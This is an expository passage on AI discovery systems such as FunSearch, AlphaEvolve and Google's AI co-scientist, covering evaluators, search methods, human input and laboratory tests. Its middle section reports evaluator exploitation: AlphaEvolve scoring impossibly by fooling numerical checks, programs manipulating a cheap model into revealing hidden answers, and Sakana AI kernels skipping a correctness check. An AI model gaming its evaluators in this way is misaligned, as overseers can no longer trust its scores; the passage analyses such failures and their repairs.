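A perfect evaluator is not enough. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also gave CP-SAT, a leading conventional solver, an exact statement of the admissible set problem. They ran 1,024 copies in parallel for at least 50 hours each. The solver found a full set for strings of length 9 but not 10. With extra constraints that mathematicians worked out by hand, it reached length 11. FunSearch reached length 12 without those constraints, and length 15 once the researchers restricted it to symmetric sets.

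To test whether the language model was necessary, the researchers replaced it with a program that randomly inserted, deleted or changed arithmetic operations in the priority function, and kept the rest of FunSearch the same. After more than 50 million programs, the search had stopped improving and its best set was still at least 240 strings short. This was better than the researchers had expected, and they credit the skeleton and the evolutionary loop. They had also spent considerable effort adjusting the mutations so that the search could in principle produce FunSearch's best programs.

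The difference in speed is more striking. According to Davis, random mutation needed more than a million programs to get within 800 strings of a full set. The language model passed that point before its 840th call, so it was over a thousand times as efficient at this stage. Most random changes to a program are useless, while a model trained on a lot of code mostly proposes changes that make sense.

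However, once the generator is a competent language model, a better one may add little. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared their usual model, Codey, with StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters. StarCoder didn't complete the set in any of five runs, but the sets it found were large enough to beat the previous lower bound on the cap set capacity.

Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, tested seven models in a new version of FunSearch and found little correlation between price and results. On cap sets in eight dimensions, GPT-4o averaged 388 points at $20 a run, and mistral-tiny averaged 387 at 80 cents. None of the models reached the record of 512, although the record-breaking program may have been in some models' training data. More computing didn't reliably help either. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of eight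 short runs costing $4 in total reached 379 points, while a single $25 run reached only 370. The researchers suspect that the model relies too heavily on its own earlier choices, which keep reappearing in the prompt.

They also report that when they asked for a function that recognises prime numbers, the system often found one in the first generation. It had much more trouble finding one that recognises numbers five less than a prime, though the two tasks are equally complex in formal terms. One obvious explanation is that code for the first task is far more common than code for the second.

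AlphaEvolve depends more on its model. Its results got worse when Novikov and colleagues used only small language models. Results also got worse when they removed evolution, left background material out of the prompt, let AlphaEvolve change only one function, or stopped it from improving the instructions in its own prompts.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* compares a cheap model with an expensive one in more detail. On an inequality about how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. If the calls were similar in length, it was about 7 to 15 times cheaper overall. It beat the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, about Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Mixing in a cheap model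 sometimes worked better than using only the expensive one. The mathematicians' explanation is that a weaker model's ideas are usually worse, but different.

This trade of quality for quantity works only because the evaluator can discard bad ideas with almost no time or compute. Someone who has to act on a single plan without testing it would be foolish to prefer the cheap model. On some scientific problems, more rounds also don't make up for a lack of ideas. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), 100 rounds of pure evolution raised a score only from 0.791 to 0.797. The results improved clearly when the system also did background research before proposing changes and had an agent to debug its code.

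### What changes during a search

A final score doesn't show whether a system found a new method or just adjusted an old one. To find out, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues assembled EvoTrace, a collection of 121 complete search records, for *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026). The records cover four open frameworks similar to AlphaEvolve, five language models and 16 tasks, six of them mathematical and ten from programming contests. Each run had 100 rounds, and the runs together produced 10,672 different programs.

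The researchers used a language model to sort the edits into nine types. Its labels exactly matched a human's for 74.5 per cent of a sample of 200 edits. The most common type was tuning, or changing numbers in the program, such as how long to search or how quickly to narrow the search. But other types were more likely to raise the score. Replacing a central part of the algorithm and making the same calculation faster each had about 1.5 times the usual odds of an improvement. Adding or removing an outside software library had 3.6 times the usual odds, though there were only 104 such edits and this was the one type where the model's labels agreed poorly with the human's.

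In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines of code the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same line of descent, usually about five rounds before. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. The path from the starting program to the best one was short, with a median of six steps in mathematics and four in the programming contests, so most of the 100 rounds went into branches that didn't lead to the best program.

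Pelleriti and colleagues then tested how much of the improvement came from tuning alone. They took 36 programs from the middle of mathematical runs, kept each program's structure fixed, and adjusted its numbers with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next ones. With only 24 evaluations per program, this improved 22 of the 36 programs. For 15 of them, they also compared the tuned score with the best score that the whole run eventually reached, and tuning matched or beat it in 13 cases. On one problem about placing points in a triangle, the full run reached 0.521, while tuning one of its earlier programs gave 0.886.

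In these mathematical runs, the model's main contribution was often a program structure it proposed partway through. Much of the later work was adjusting numbers, which requires an evaluator but hardly any imagination. Without an evaluator, someone could still get a structure from the model, but would have no good way to set the numbers or choose between several structures.

The model could usually come up with the good idea again when the prompt contained the right earlier programs. The researchers took 36 prompts that had led to a new best score and gave each one to a model ten more times. It almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically recovered 76 per cent of the original score.

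### Simpler methods with the same evaluator

If success came mainly from the evolutionary search, removing most of it should make the results much worse. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests two very simple methods. One asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other works in generations, and each prompt includes a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors. It uses scores only to pick the final winner.

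They compared these methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, giving each method a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the method with generations did so on six. The method with generations also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published result on four, probably with a much smaller budget. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming contest problems.

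One reason for caution is that ShinkaEvolve had only one run per mathematical problem because of the cost. Another is that the simple methods fell far short of AlphaEvolve on some problems. In 11 dimensions, they arranged 438 spheres around a central one, compared with AlphaEvolve's 593. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a paper on another open system, also reports ablations in which no single part could explain how well the parts worked together. But Gideoni and colleagues point to a later study, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment, in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding formal proofs.

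The good results from randomly chosen earlier programs are hard to reconcile with *DeltaEvolve*, where random selection ruined the search. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one possible explanation is that many programs for these mathematical problems contain their own search, as in AlphaEvolve's search mode. The score then guides the search inside each program even if it isn't used to choose what goes into the prompt.

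Both simple methods still need the evaluator. Gideoni and colleagues also found that changing what the evaluator accepts can matter more than changing the search. One of the nine problems is about an uncertainty inequality, which limits how far a function and its frequency spectrum can both be concentrated. AlphaEvolve and all the methods in the comparison lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions and be easier to optimise, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

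Another of their experiments used a noisy evaluator. The task was to design a scaffold, a series of calls to a language model that together solve competition mathematics questions. Because each test was expensive, the three search methods judged scaffolds on few questions, and chance had a large effect on the scores. All three chose scaffolds that did worse on new questions than a simple hand-written majority vote, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. The researchers then improved the evaluator by retesting the most promising scaffolds more thoroughly before choosing one. With this change, even independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

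### What people contribute

People write the evaluator, the starting program and the prompt, and in the comparison above this work had a large effect. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square contains expert hints, such as putting larger circles near the centre and using a particular kind of optimisation routine. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three with a plain statement of the problem.

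*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports the same experience with AlphaEvolve. The system always did much better when the user was an expert on the particular problem, and good advice in the prompt almost always improved the result significantly. AlphaEvolve would keep to the general idea of the advice and try to get the most out of it.

Their clearest example is about Nikodym sets, which are defined on a q × q grid of points with an arithmetic in which lines wrap around. Every point of the grid must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is a small set, so a better construction leaves out more points. When q is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) points. AlphaEvolve, working without hints, left out only about q log q. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that is about 94,000 points instead of a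 million.

The team then reran the experiment, this time telling the model in the prompt that a set of the better size was possible, but not how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually several that matched the known result. Telling the model that a better answer existed was apparently enough to change what it tried. This kind of hint is available only when somebody already knows, or correctly guesses, what is possible, and a strategist planning something that has never been done doesn't have it.

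In three dimensions, by contrast, AlphaEvolve proposed a promising but complicated construction, and the mathematicians simplified it by hand and added ideas from probability. Their version was better than both AlphaEvolve's and the best one in the literature.

Choosing a good score also takes skill. In one problem, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. The natural score is the number of cylinders that touch, but it stays the same while the cylinders move closer together, so it doesn't show the search's progress. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked faster and better.

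Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied this work more closely by giving 11 mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve through a new interface. Over three months, the group set up more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each on average. The mathematicians usually started with a clear goal but had not yet put it in a form AlphaEvolve could use. They ran an experiment, looked at the results, and changed the problem statement, the constraints or the score. Bäuerle and colleagues call this "intentmaking", because users often find out exactly what they want only by seeing what the system does with their first attempt.

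Experts at Google DeepMind had already spent months learning which formulations work, such as asking for a search program instead of a finished construction. The interface included an assistant that gave new users this advice. Most of the researchers worked for Google DeepMind and had built the interface, so they had an interest in showing that this human involvement matters. But their account is consistent with the independent findings of Gideoni and colleagues.

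The experiments support the second step of the argument about strategy, that the discoveries depended on the verifier. The language model was also essential, since neither random mutation nor a conventional solver came close to the same results. People had also done much of the thinking before the search began, when they turned a vague question into a score that rewarded progress. A military or political planner would have to do the same with a question such as how to make an opponent back down, and it is much less clear what the score should be.

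### Are the results creative?

Davis thinks that FunSearch's success shows nothing about the language model's mathematical ability. The model isn't told that it is working on cap sets, and it isn't shown the skeleton, the evaluator or the goal. It receives two functions and writes a third that resembles them, a million times over. Davis argues that even a superhuman mathematician in the model's place would have no opportunity to use its abilities, because nobody would tell it what the problem was. He considers the researchers' discovery of a symmetry in FunSearch's program the most interesting part of the project, but says that "99.99% of the credit" belongs to the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg.

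This is a strong objection to calling the language model in FunSearch creative, but a weaker one to calling the results creative, since Boden's definition doesn't require the source of an idea to understand its purpose. It also applies less to AlphaEvolve, whose prompts can explain the problem and include relevant background. If the model's understanding made no difference there, better models and expert hints would not have helped as much as they did. In later notes, Davis describes AlphaEvolve as the same basic idea with significant technical extensions, and acknowledges that it has worked on many more problems.

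EvoTrace reports that systems similar to AlphaEvolve spend much of their time tuning numbers and repeating themselves. This fits the view of the team that tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, who consider it the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. The best evidence against this view is the unexpected structure in AlphaEvolve's code for the problem about permutations.

There are 24 ways to order four items, called permutations. Each can be drawn as four rooks on a 4×4 board, with one rook in every row and column. In 16 of them, each quarter of the board contains exactly one rook. Four independent yes-or-no choices determine one of these 16, just as they determine a corner of a four-dimensional cube. In the Bruhat order, one permutation is above another if it can be reached from the other by a series of swaps that each put more pairs of items out of order. The 16 permutations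 consist of a lowest one, a highest one, and every permutation between them in this order. Such a set is called a hypercube, here of dimension 4.

An older construction gave a dimension of about 1.5n for n items. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) proved that the dimension can reach (n/2) log₂ n whenever n is a power of 2. For 1,024 items, that raises the dimension from 1,534 to 5,120, and the maximum is at most twice that. The improvement grows with n, unlike AlphaEvolve's usual small gains.

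The evaluator scored pairs of permutations by their d-invariant, a number from another part of the theory that a computer can easily calculate. Nobody had asked AlphaEvolve to find a hypercube. It wrote a program whose permutations scored well for the values of n that the evaluator tried. The mathematicians could read the program and worked out within a few days why it succeeded. They then proved the hypercube theorem by showing that the pattern continues for larger n. They write that small examples would have led people to expect no hypercubes of this size.

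How much creativity this shows is debatable. The d-invariant is closely related to hypercubes, so the score guided the search in roughly the right direction. The problem was natural, but little had been written about it, and experts might have found the same pattern if more of them had looked. Permutations that spread out evenly in this way had also already appeared in methods for numerical integration and in mathematical finance. The lowest permutation in the hypercube comes from writing each number in binary and reversing its digits, so with four digits, 1 (0001) goes to 8 (1000). Programmers have used this reversal for decades, for instance in fast Fourier transforms.

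The result is still creative by Boden's definition, since it was new, valuable and surprising to people who knew the subject well. In her terms, it is probably an unfamiliar use of a familiar idea rather than one that the old way of thinking had ruled out. An evaluator scored AlphaEvolve's attempts along the way, and the mathematicians who recognised the hypercube had time to study it and prove that it was real.

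## What happens when the evaluator can be fooled?

AlphaEvolve produced impossible scores on the first problem that the team of four mathematicians gave it. The aim was to find a function that overlaps heavily with a copy of itself shifted sideways, for every shift between 0 and 1. The overlap is the integral of the product of the two functions, and it is measured relative to the square of the area under the original. Mathematicians already had a function that scores about 0.37, and had proved that no function can score above 0.411.

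The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, from a limited number of points. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that this method measured wrongly, and so got scores that no function can reach. The mathematicians call this the "cheating phenomenon". It also occurred when a condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator tested it only at separate points. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it is 0 at all eleven points, although it is negative everywhere between them. A grid ten times finer would reject this function but accept −sin²(100πx).

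In *Math discovery at scale*, Tao (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as "extremely good" at finding such exploits. Some were degenerate solutions, and others relied on scoring that was too lenient with approximate answers. This requires no intention to cheat, because the loop keeps the highest-scoring programs regardless of why they scored well.

### Why more search makes a flawed check worse

Suppose the true quality of candidates averages 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10. The evaluator's score is the true quality plus a random error, which averages 0 and also has a standard deviation of 10. Both follow a normal distribution. For a candidate picked at random, the score is right on average. But the candidate with the highest score probably has a lucky error as well as good quality. On average,

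gap between the winner's score and its true quality = (winner's score − average score) × error variance ÷ (quality variance + error variance).

Here the two variances are equal, so half of the winner's lead over the average is luck. Both the lead and the part due to luck grow with the number of candidates.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Gap | True quality if 1 candidate in 10,000 exploits a bug |
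|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71.8 | 60.9 | 10.9 | 60.9 |
| 100 | 85.5 | 67.7 | 17.7 | 67.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.8 | 72.9 | 22.9 | 70.7 |
| 10,000 | 104.5 | 77.2 | 27.2 | 60.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 118.8 | 84.4 | 34.4 | 50.0 |

With purely random errors, more search still finds better candidates, although their scores overstate their quality. The last column adds a bug that gives one candidate in 10,000 a score of 1,000, whatever its quality. This hardly matters in a small search, which will probably include no such candidate. A search of a million candidates will include about 100, so the winner is almost certainly one of them. Its average quality is 50, no better than that of a candidate picked at random.

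Reducing the evaluator's random errors almost removes the first problem. If they have a standard deviation of 1 instead of 10, the gap for a million candidates is only about half a point. But this doesn't help with the bug. Retesting will usually expose a lucky candidate, but one that exploits the bug will get the same high score every time.

Evolutionary code search is more vulnerable than this example because its candidates aren't independent. A program that gets a very high score by exploiting the evaluator becomes a parent, so its code appears in later prompts, and the language model can copy or refine the exploit. Exploits are therefore much worse than the random false positives of the previous section, which don't become more common as the search goes on.

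The mathematicians saw this happen in a guessing game. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that identified hidden mathematical functions. The program earned 1,000 units of play money for each correct guess, and could pay 10 units to ask a simple question of a second language model, which was given the answer and told never to reveal it. Each test involved about a hundred functions and several questions about each, so the team could only afford a very cheap model. At first, AlphaEvolve's programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later programs worded the question so that the cheap model sometimes repeated the function in its reply, and the programs that got it to do so fastest scored best. The team then restricted the model's answers to "yes" or "no", which worked better but still had limitations.

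Evaluators can also be fooled when scoring GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. Pelleriti and colleagues note that a kernel's running time makes a good score for evolutionary search. Running time is easy to measure, but the evaluator also has to confirm that a faster kernel still gives the right answer. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced large speed-ups from a system that evolves kernels. The company soon acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

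AlphaEvolve fooled its evaluators in some cases, but this didn't prevent its real successes, because the mathematicians could recognise an impossible score and rewrite the evaluator. For the problem about overlaps, they had a proven upper limit to compare the score with.

### Scores that don't carry over to new tests

A program can also score too well without exploiting a bug, by overfitting to the cases the evaluator tests. One of the 67 problems, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to cover an n × n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The instructions asked AlphaEvolve for a method that worked for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares such as 36 and 2,025, so performance on other values didn't affect the score. AlphaEvolve found the best possible tilings for all perfect squares,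 but one program that did so gave inconsistent results for other values of n.

Pelleriti and colleagues measured overfitting in programming contests, where the organisers keep a private set of tests for the final ranking. The four search frameworks used only the public tests. The researchers then ran the private tests on the starting program and the program with the best public score, for 30 combinations of framework and problem. In nine combinations, the public and private scores both improved. In another nine, the public score improved but the private score got worse. In the remaining twelve, the private score didn't change.

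Results on the same problem varied between frameworks. On one problem, the framework OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, although its public score had gone up. On another, three of the four frameworks overfitted. Pelleriti and colleagues say that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems, but their table shows three above that level (3 of 8, 3 of 9 and 2 of 6). These numbers are small, and six of the nine private losses were 200 points or less, but they are enough to show that a rising public score doesn't guarantee any real improvement.

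### Passing the tests and being accepted

Even new tests only measure what someone has thought to test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and an AI system solves one by writing a patch that passes the automatic tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written patches. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

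The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and they accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted had an adjusted score of 50 per cent. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the success rate on the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the original problem.

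This result should be read cautiously. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The AI systems had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer could normally revise a patch after criticism, and METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the faults. Each system submitted only one patch per problem, so the gap didn't come from picking the best of thousands. A search that selected patches by these tests alone could widen the gap, because the score wouldn't penalize unreadable code or damage to other parts of the code.

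Tests can make the opposite mistake too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a correct solution that works differently. In a small sample, METR found that tests had wrongly rejected a patch for only 1 of 27 problems. But this error matters for creativity because a test based on the expected solution will tend to reject unexpected ones. The search then makes the model look less inventive than it is, and the rejected solutions go unnoticed.

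### Repairing the evaluator

Some errors come from the way computers handle numbers. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 equals about 0.00000000000000006 instead of 0. This is harmless for most purposes, but the evaluator for the uncertainty inequality had to find the last place where a function changes sign, where a tiny error can turn a negative value into a positive one. The mathematicians tried a fast floating-point evaluator, which they call "leaky", and a more reliable one that used exact fractions but lost some of the speed that makes a verifier cheap. For a related problem about packing spheres, they had to use exact fractions and extra digits.

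When an exact calculation is impractical, the evaluator can use a guaranteed bound. One problem is to find the largest solid object that can move through a corridor with two turns in different planes. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of small movements, so the team instead divided the object into small cells and counted only those that certainly stayed inside the corridor the whole way. AlphaEvolve's object has a volume of at least 1.81 by this count, and probably about 1.84, compared with estimates of 1.74 and 1.77 for two earlier designs. Any remaining error makes the score too low, so a search can't benefit from it.

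A tolerance is also safe if a theorem justifies it. In the problem of arranging 593 spheres around a central one, the computer's solution could have tiny overlaps. The mathematicians accepted it only when the total overlap was below about 10⁻²⁰, which is small enough to prove that an exact solution exists nearby.

Held-out tests, which the search never uses, can reveal overfitting and lucky scores. In the example above, the winner among a million candidates scores 118.8 in the search but would average 84.4 on a new test. The new test measures the candidate without improving it. Finding a better candidate requires a more accurate evaluator during the search. Averaging four independent tests of every candidate would cut the gap between the winner's search score and its true quality from 34.4 points to 10.9 and raise its true quality to 93.5, but it would take four times as many tests. Held-out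 tests also become less reliable with repeated use. If developers keep changing a system until it does well on them, they are selecting for errors in those tests too.

Formal proof goes furthest, because it can cover infinitely many cases at once and leaves no gaps between test points. But the proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. These repairs differ in how much someone has to know about the goal beforehand:

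| Repair | What it prevents | Does it need a precise statement of the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | Rounding errors in the score | Yes, as a formula |
| Guaranteed bounds | Scores that are too high | Yes, as a formula whose error has a known limit |
| Formal proof | Mistakes in cases that nobody tested | Yes, as a theorem |
| Held-out tests | Overfitting and lucky scores | No, but the new cases have to resemble real use |
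| Expert review | Faults that the tests leave out | No, but it is slow, and experts disagree |

The maintainers in METR's experiment, for example, could recognise a bad patch without having a complete definition of a good one.

### What this means for simulators

A planner who has no formula for success might score plans in a simulator. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that simulation can't replace experience of the real world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed thinks an AI that improves itself against simulations and benchmarks would get better scores without gaining the abilities those scores are meant to measure. His main reason is that success in most fields depends on what other people know and want. The builders of a simulator don't have this information, and some of it doesn't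 exist until people react to something new.

Reed admits his claims are bombastic and supports them largely with analogies, such as his own carefully prepared board-game strategies, which collapse within minutes. Google's data-centre scheduler is a counterexample to the broadest version of his argument, since a simulator predicted its performance well. But computing jobs don't change their behaviour to defeat a scheduler, while an opponent in a conflict would.

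Selecting among many plans makes this difference more serious. A simulated opponent has to be based on assumptions or past behaviour, so it is likely to be least accurate in situations that have never come up, which are the kind a creative plan tries to create. A search through millions of plans would favour those to which the simulated opponent responds worse than the real one would. If a language model plays the opponent, the search may find wording that makes the model give in, as in the guessing game. The score would keep rising with more computing, even if the plans were getting worse.

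A flawed simulator can still be useful. If its errors are mostly small and random, the best plan from a large search will still be better than an average one, though not as good as its score suggests. The danger comes from large errors that a search can find repeatedly, and the fixes for these work less well here than in mathematics. Exact arithmetic would only calculate the consequences of uncertain assumptions more precisely, and a proof would apply only to the simulated conflict. A planner could keep a second simulator, built by other people, for a final test. This would expose errors that the two simulators don't share, but both might be wrong about the opponent in the same way.

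## What happens when a discovery can only be checked in a laboratory?

No program can calculate whether a drug will stop leukaemia cells from growing, so someone has to grow the cells, add the drug at several doses and wait. Google's AI co-scientist works on questions like this. Google announced it in February 2025 and published a peer-reviewed account in *Nature* in May 2026. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about that paper and another on a similar system, describes the co-scientist as general-purpose, although its first tests have mostly been in biomedicine.

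The co-scientist can't run experiments, so it has to choose which of its many hypotheses a scientist should test. It does this by having a language model judge debates comparing the hypotheses.

### Agents and a tournament

The co-scientist is a team of agents, which are copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 model with different instructions. A supervisor agent divides the work among them. If a scientist is looking for an existing drug that might treat leukaemia, the process goes like this:

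1. The scientist describes the goal in ordinary language, along with any conditions, such as doses that a laboratory can test.
2. The generation agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses. It can also simulate a discussion between experts to develop an idea.
3. The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for quality, novelty and plausibility, a job that PsyPost's *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* compares to peer review. It can also split a hypothesis into its assumptions and examine each one separately.
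4. The ranking agent runs a tournament between the hypotheses. A further agent measures how similar they are, so that close rivals can meet.
5. The evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the leading ones, for example by combining two of them or simplifying one. The new versions enter the tournament beside the originals, so a bad revision can't replace a good idea.
6. The meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep coming up and adds them to the other agents' prompts for the next round. At the end, it writes an overview for the scientist.

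Like FunSearch, the co-scientist keeps a stock of candidates and builds new ones from the best. But FunSearch measures how good each candidate is by running it, while the co-scientist uses a model to estimate this.

Every hypothesis starts the tournament with a rating of 1,200. When two of them meet, the model decides which is better, after a simulated debate of several turns if both are near the top, or after a single comparison if they are not. The ratings then change according to the Elo system, which chess players use. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that A wins is

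E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

A's rating then changes by K × (result − E_A), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K determines how fast ratings move. With K = 32, a common value in chess, a newcomer rated 1,200 has a 24 per cent chance of beating a hypothesis rated 1,400 and gains about 24 points if it does. If the higher-rated hypothesis wins, it gains about 8.

These ratings measure how persuasive a hypothesis is to a language model, not whether it is true. Even if every hypothesis about a question is false, one of them still ranks first. A rating of 1,600 means only that a hypothesis has beaten others in the same tournament, whereas the size of FunSearch's 512-point cap set doesn't depend on what else FunSearch has found.

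Gemini also writes the hypotheses, reviews them and judges the debates, so a mistaken belief in the model can survive all three stages. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, makes this objection to another system, Sakana AI's AI Scientist, which writes whole research papers and uses a language model to decide which are acceptable. That reviewer shares the biases of the model that did the work. The co-scientist has some protection because its reviewing agent can look up published findings, but these may be little help in judging a really new idea.

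### Does a higher rating mean a better answer?

Google's researchers tested the ratings on GPQA diamond, a set of 198 very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The co-scientist produced several answers to each question and rated them. Higher-rated answers were correct more often, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4 per cent of the questions.

So persuasiveness and truth were somewhat correlated. But experts already know the answers to these questions, and a model may recognise a correct answer because it agrees with what the model has read. An original hypothesis may look unlikely given the existing literature. The test doesn't show how well the ratings work for such hypotheses, which matter most for discovery.

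The researchers also tracked the ratings across 203 research goals that scientists had given the system. The best hypotheses got higher ratings as the co-scientist used more computing time on a goal. But these goals had no answer key. As with a flawed evaluator, the rising ratings could mean either that the later hypotheses were better or that the system had got better at writing hypotheses that its own judge rates highly.

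### Drugs for leukaemia

Acute myeloid leukaemia is an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells. Google's researchers asked the co-scientist to find existing drugs that might work against it (drug repurposing). They started from about 2,300 approved drugs and 33 types of cancer. According to Google Cloud's *Accelerating Scientific Breakthroughs with AI* (2026), the co-scientist wrote its suggestions in the style of grant proposals, and cancer specialists reviewed them and chose which to test.

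The laboratory first tested five drugs that already had some evidence from earlier research. Three of them, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, inhibited the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. The usual measure is the IC50, the concentration that halves growth, so a lower IC50 means a more potent drug. For binimetinib, an approved melanoma treatment, it was as low as 7 nanomolar.

The researchers then asked for candidates with no earlier evidence for this disease and tested three. One, KIRA6, worked in three leukaemia cell lines, with IC50s of 13, 517 and 817 nanomolar. KIRA6 is a research compound that doctors can't prescribe, although Google Cloud presents the project as finding new uses for approved drugs.

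One success in three gives a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 91 per cent, so the true success rate could be almost anything. The 2025 experiments also lacked a comparison group of drugs that the co-scientist had ranked low or that the specialists had picked without its help. Many compounds harm cancer cells at some dose, so without such a group it is hard to know how much the ranking contributed.

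A cell line is also only a proxy for a patient. A drug can kill cells in a dish and still fail because it doesn't reach the tumour or because it harms healthy tissue. Nature Asia reports that the researchers call for rigorous preclinical and clinical tests before anyone treats these drugs as therapies. Those tests would take years, compared with days for the laboratory work.

### Targets for liver fibrosis

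Liver fibrosis is scarring that can lead to cirrhosis, which causes more than 1.4 million deaths a year, according to Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026). Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, asked the co-scientist which epigenetic changes might drive the disease. Epigenetic changes are chemical changes that affect a gene's activity without altering its sequence. The system proposed histone deacetylases, DNMT1 and BRD4, which are proteins involved in such changes, and suggested existing drugs that act on them.

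Peltz's group tested the drugs on organoids, small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. The drugs against histone deacetylases and BRD4 reduced scarring without poisoning the cells, but the one against DNMT1 did not. Vorinostat, an approved lymphoma drug that acts on histone deacetylases, also prevented 91 per cent of the changes in DNA packaging that a scar-promoting signal normally causes. The study appeared in *Advanced Science* in 2025.

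Unlike the leukaemia tests, this experiment compared the co-scientist's choices with an expert's. Two of the co-scientist's three drug targets worked, while neither of the two that Peltz chose himself did. The result is encouraging, but the experiment was much too small to show that the system has better judgement than Peltz. If all five targets had been equally likely to work, both successes would still have been among the co-scientist's three in 3 cases out of 10.

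These ideas may not have been very new, either. ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025), a personal blog post, relays the criticism that researchers had already studied the drugs for liver fibrosis. The blog is a weak source, but the criticism is at least partly right, because researchers reported as early as 2015 that blocking BRD4 reduces liver fibrosis in mice. The co-scientist picked two promising options out of a very large literature. That is useful to a laboratory with time for five tests, but it is a different achievement from proposing a target nobody had considered.

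Google DeepMind's *Accelerating discovery of liver disease mechanisms* (2026) describes another, later project, in which the researcher Filippo Menolascina uses the co-scientist to look for drug combinations and to understand why resmetirom, an approved liver disease treatment, helps only some patients. This is the company's own account, and no independent group appears to have repeated the leukaemia or liver experiments.

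### The puzzle of the borrowed tails

The third biological case tested the co-scientist on a question whose answer only one team knew. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London study how genes move between bacteria, one way that antibiotic resistance spreads. Some genes travel with the help of phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a capsid, or shell, that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. A given tail fits only certain bacteria, so most phages infect a narrow range of species.

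Capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or cf-PICIs, are stretches of DNA in a bacterium's chromosome that carry instructions for a capsid but not for a tail. Biologists had nonetheless found nearly identical cf-PICIs in very different species, and did not know how they had got there. Penadés's team found that the capsids attach to tails from many phages. With a new tail, a cf-PICI can enter a species that it could not otherwise reach.

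The team had not yet published this when Google proposed a test. According to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, the scientists had been thinking about the topic for more than ten years and deliberately chose a question they had already explored in their own experiments. Confirming a new hypothesis can take decades, as Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) note in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*. Because the team had already finished the slow verification, they could grade the answer as soon as it arrived.

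The co-scientist took about two days, and its top-ranked hypothesis matched the team's finding. Gottweis and colleagues also assessed its next four hypotheses and report that some opened new lines of research in their laboratories. *Cell* published both this study and the team's own experiments in 2025, according to Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*.

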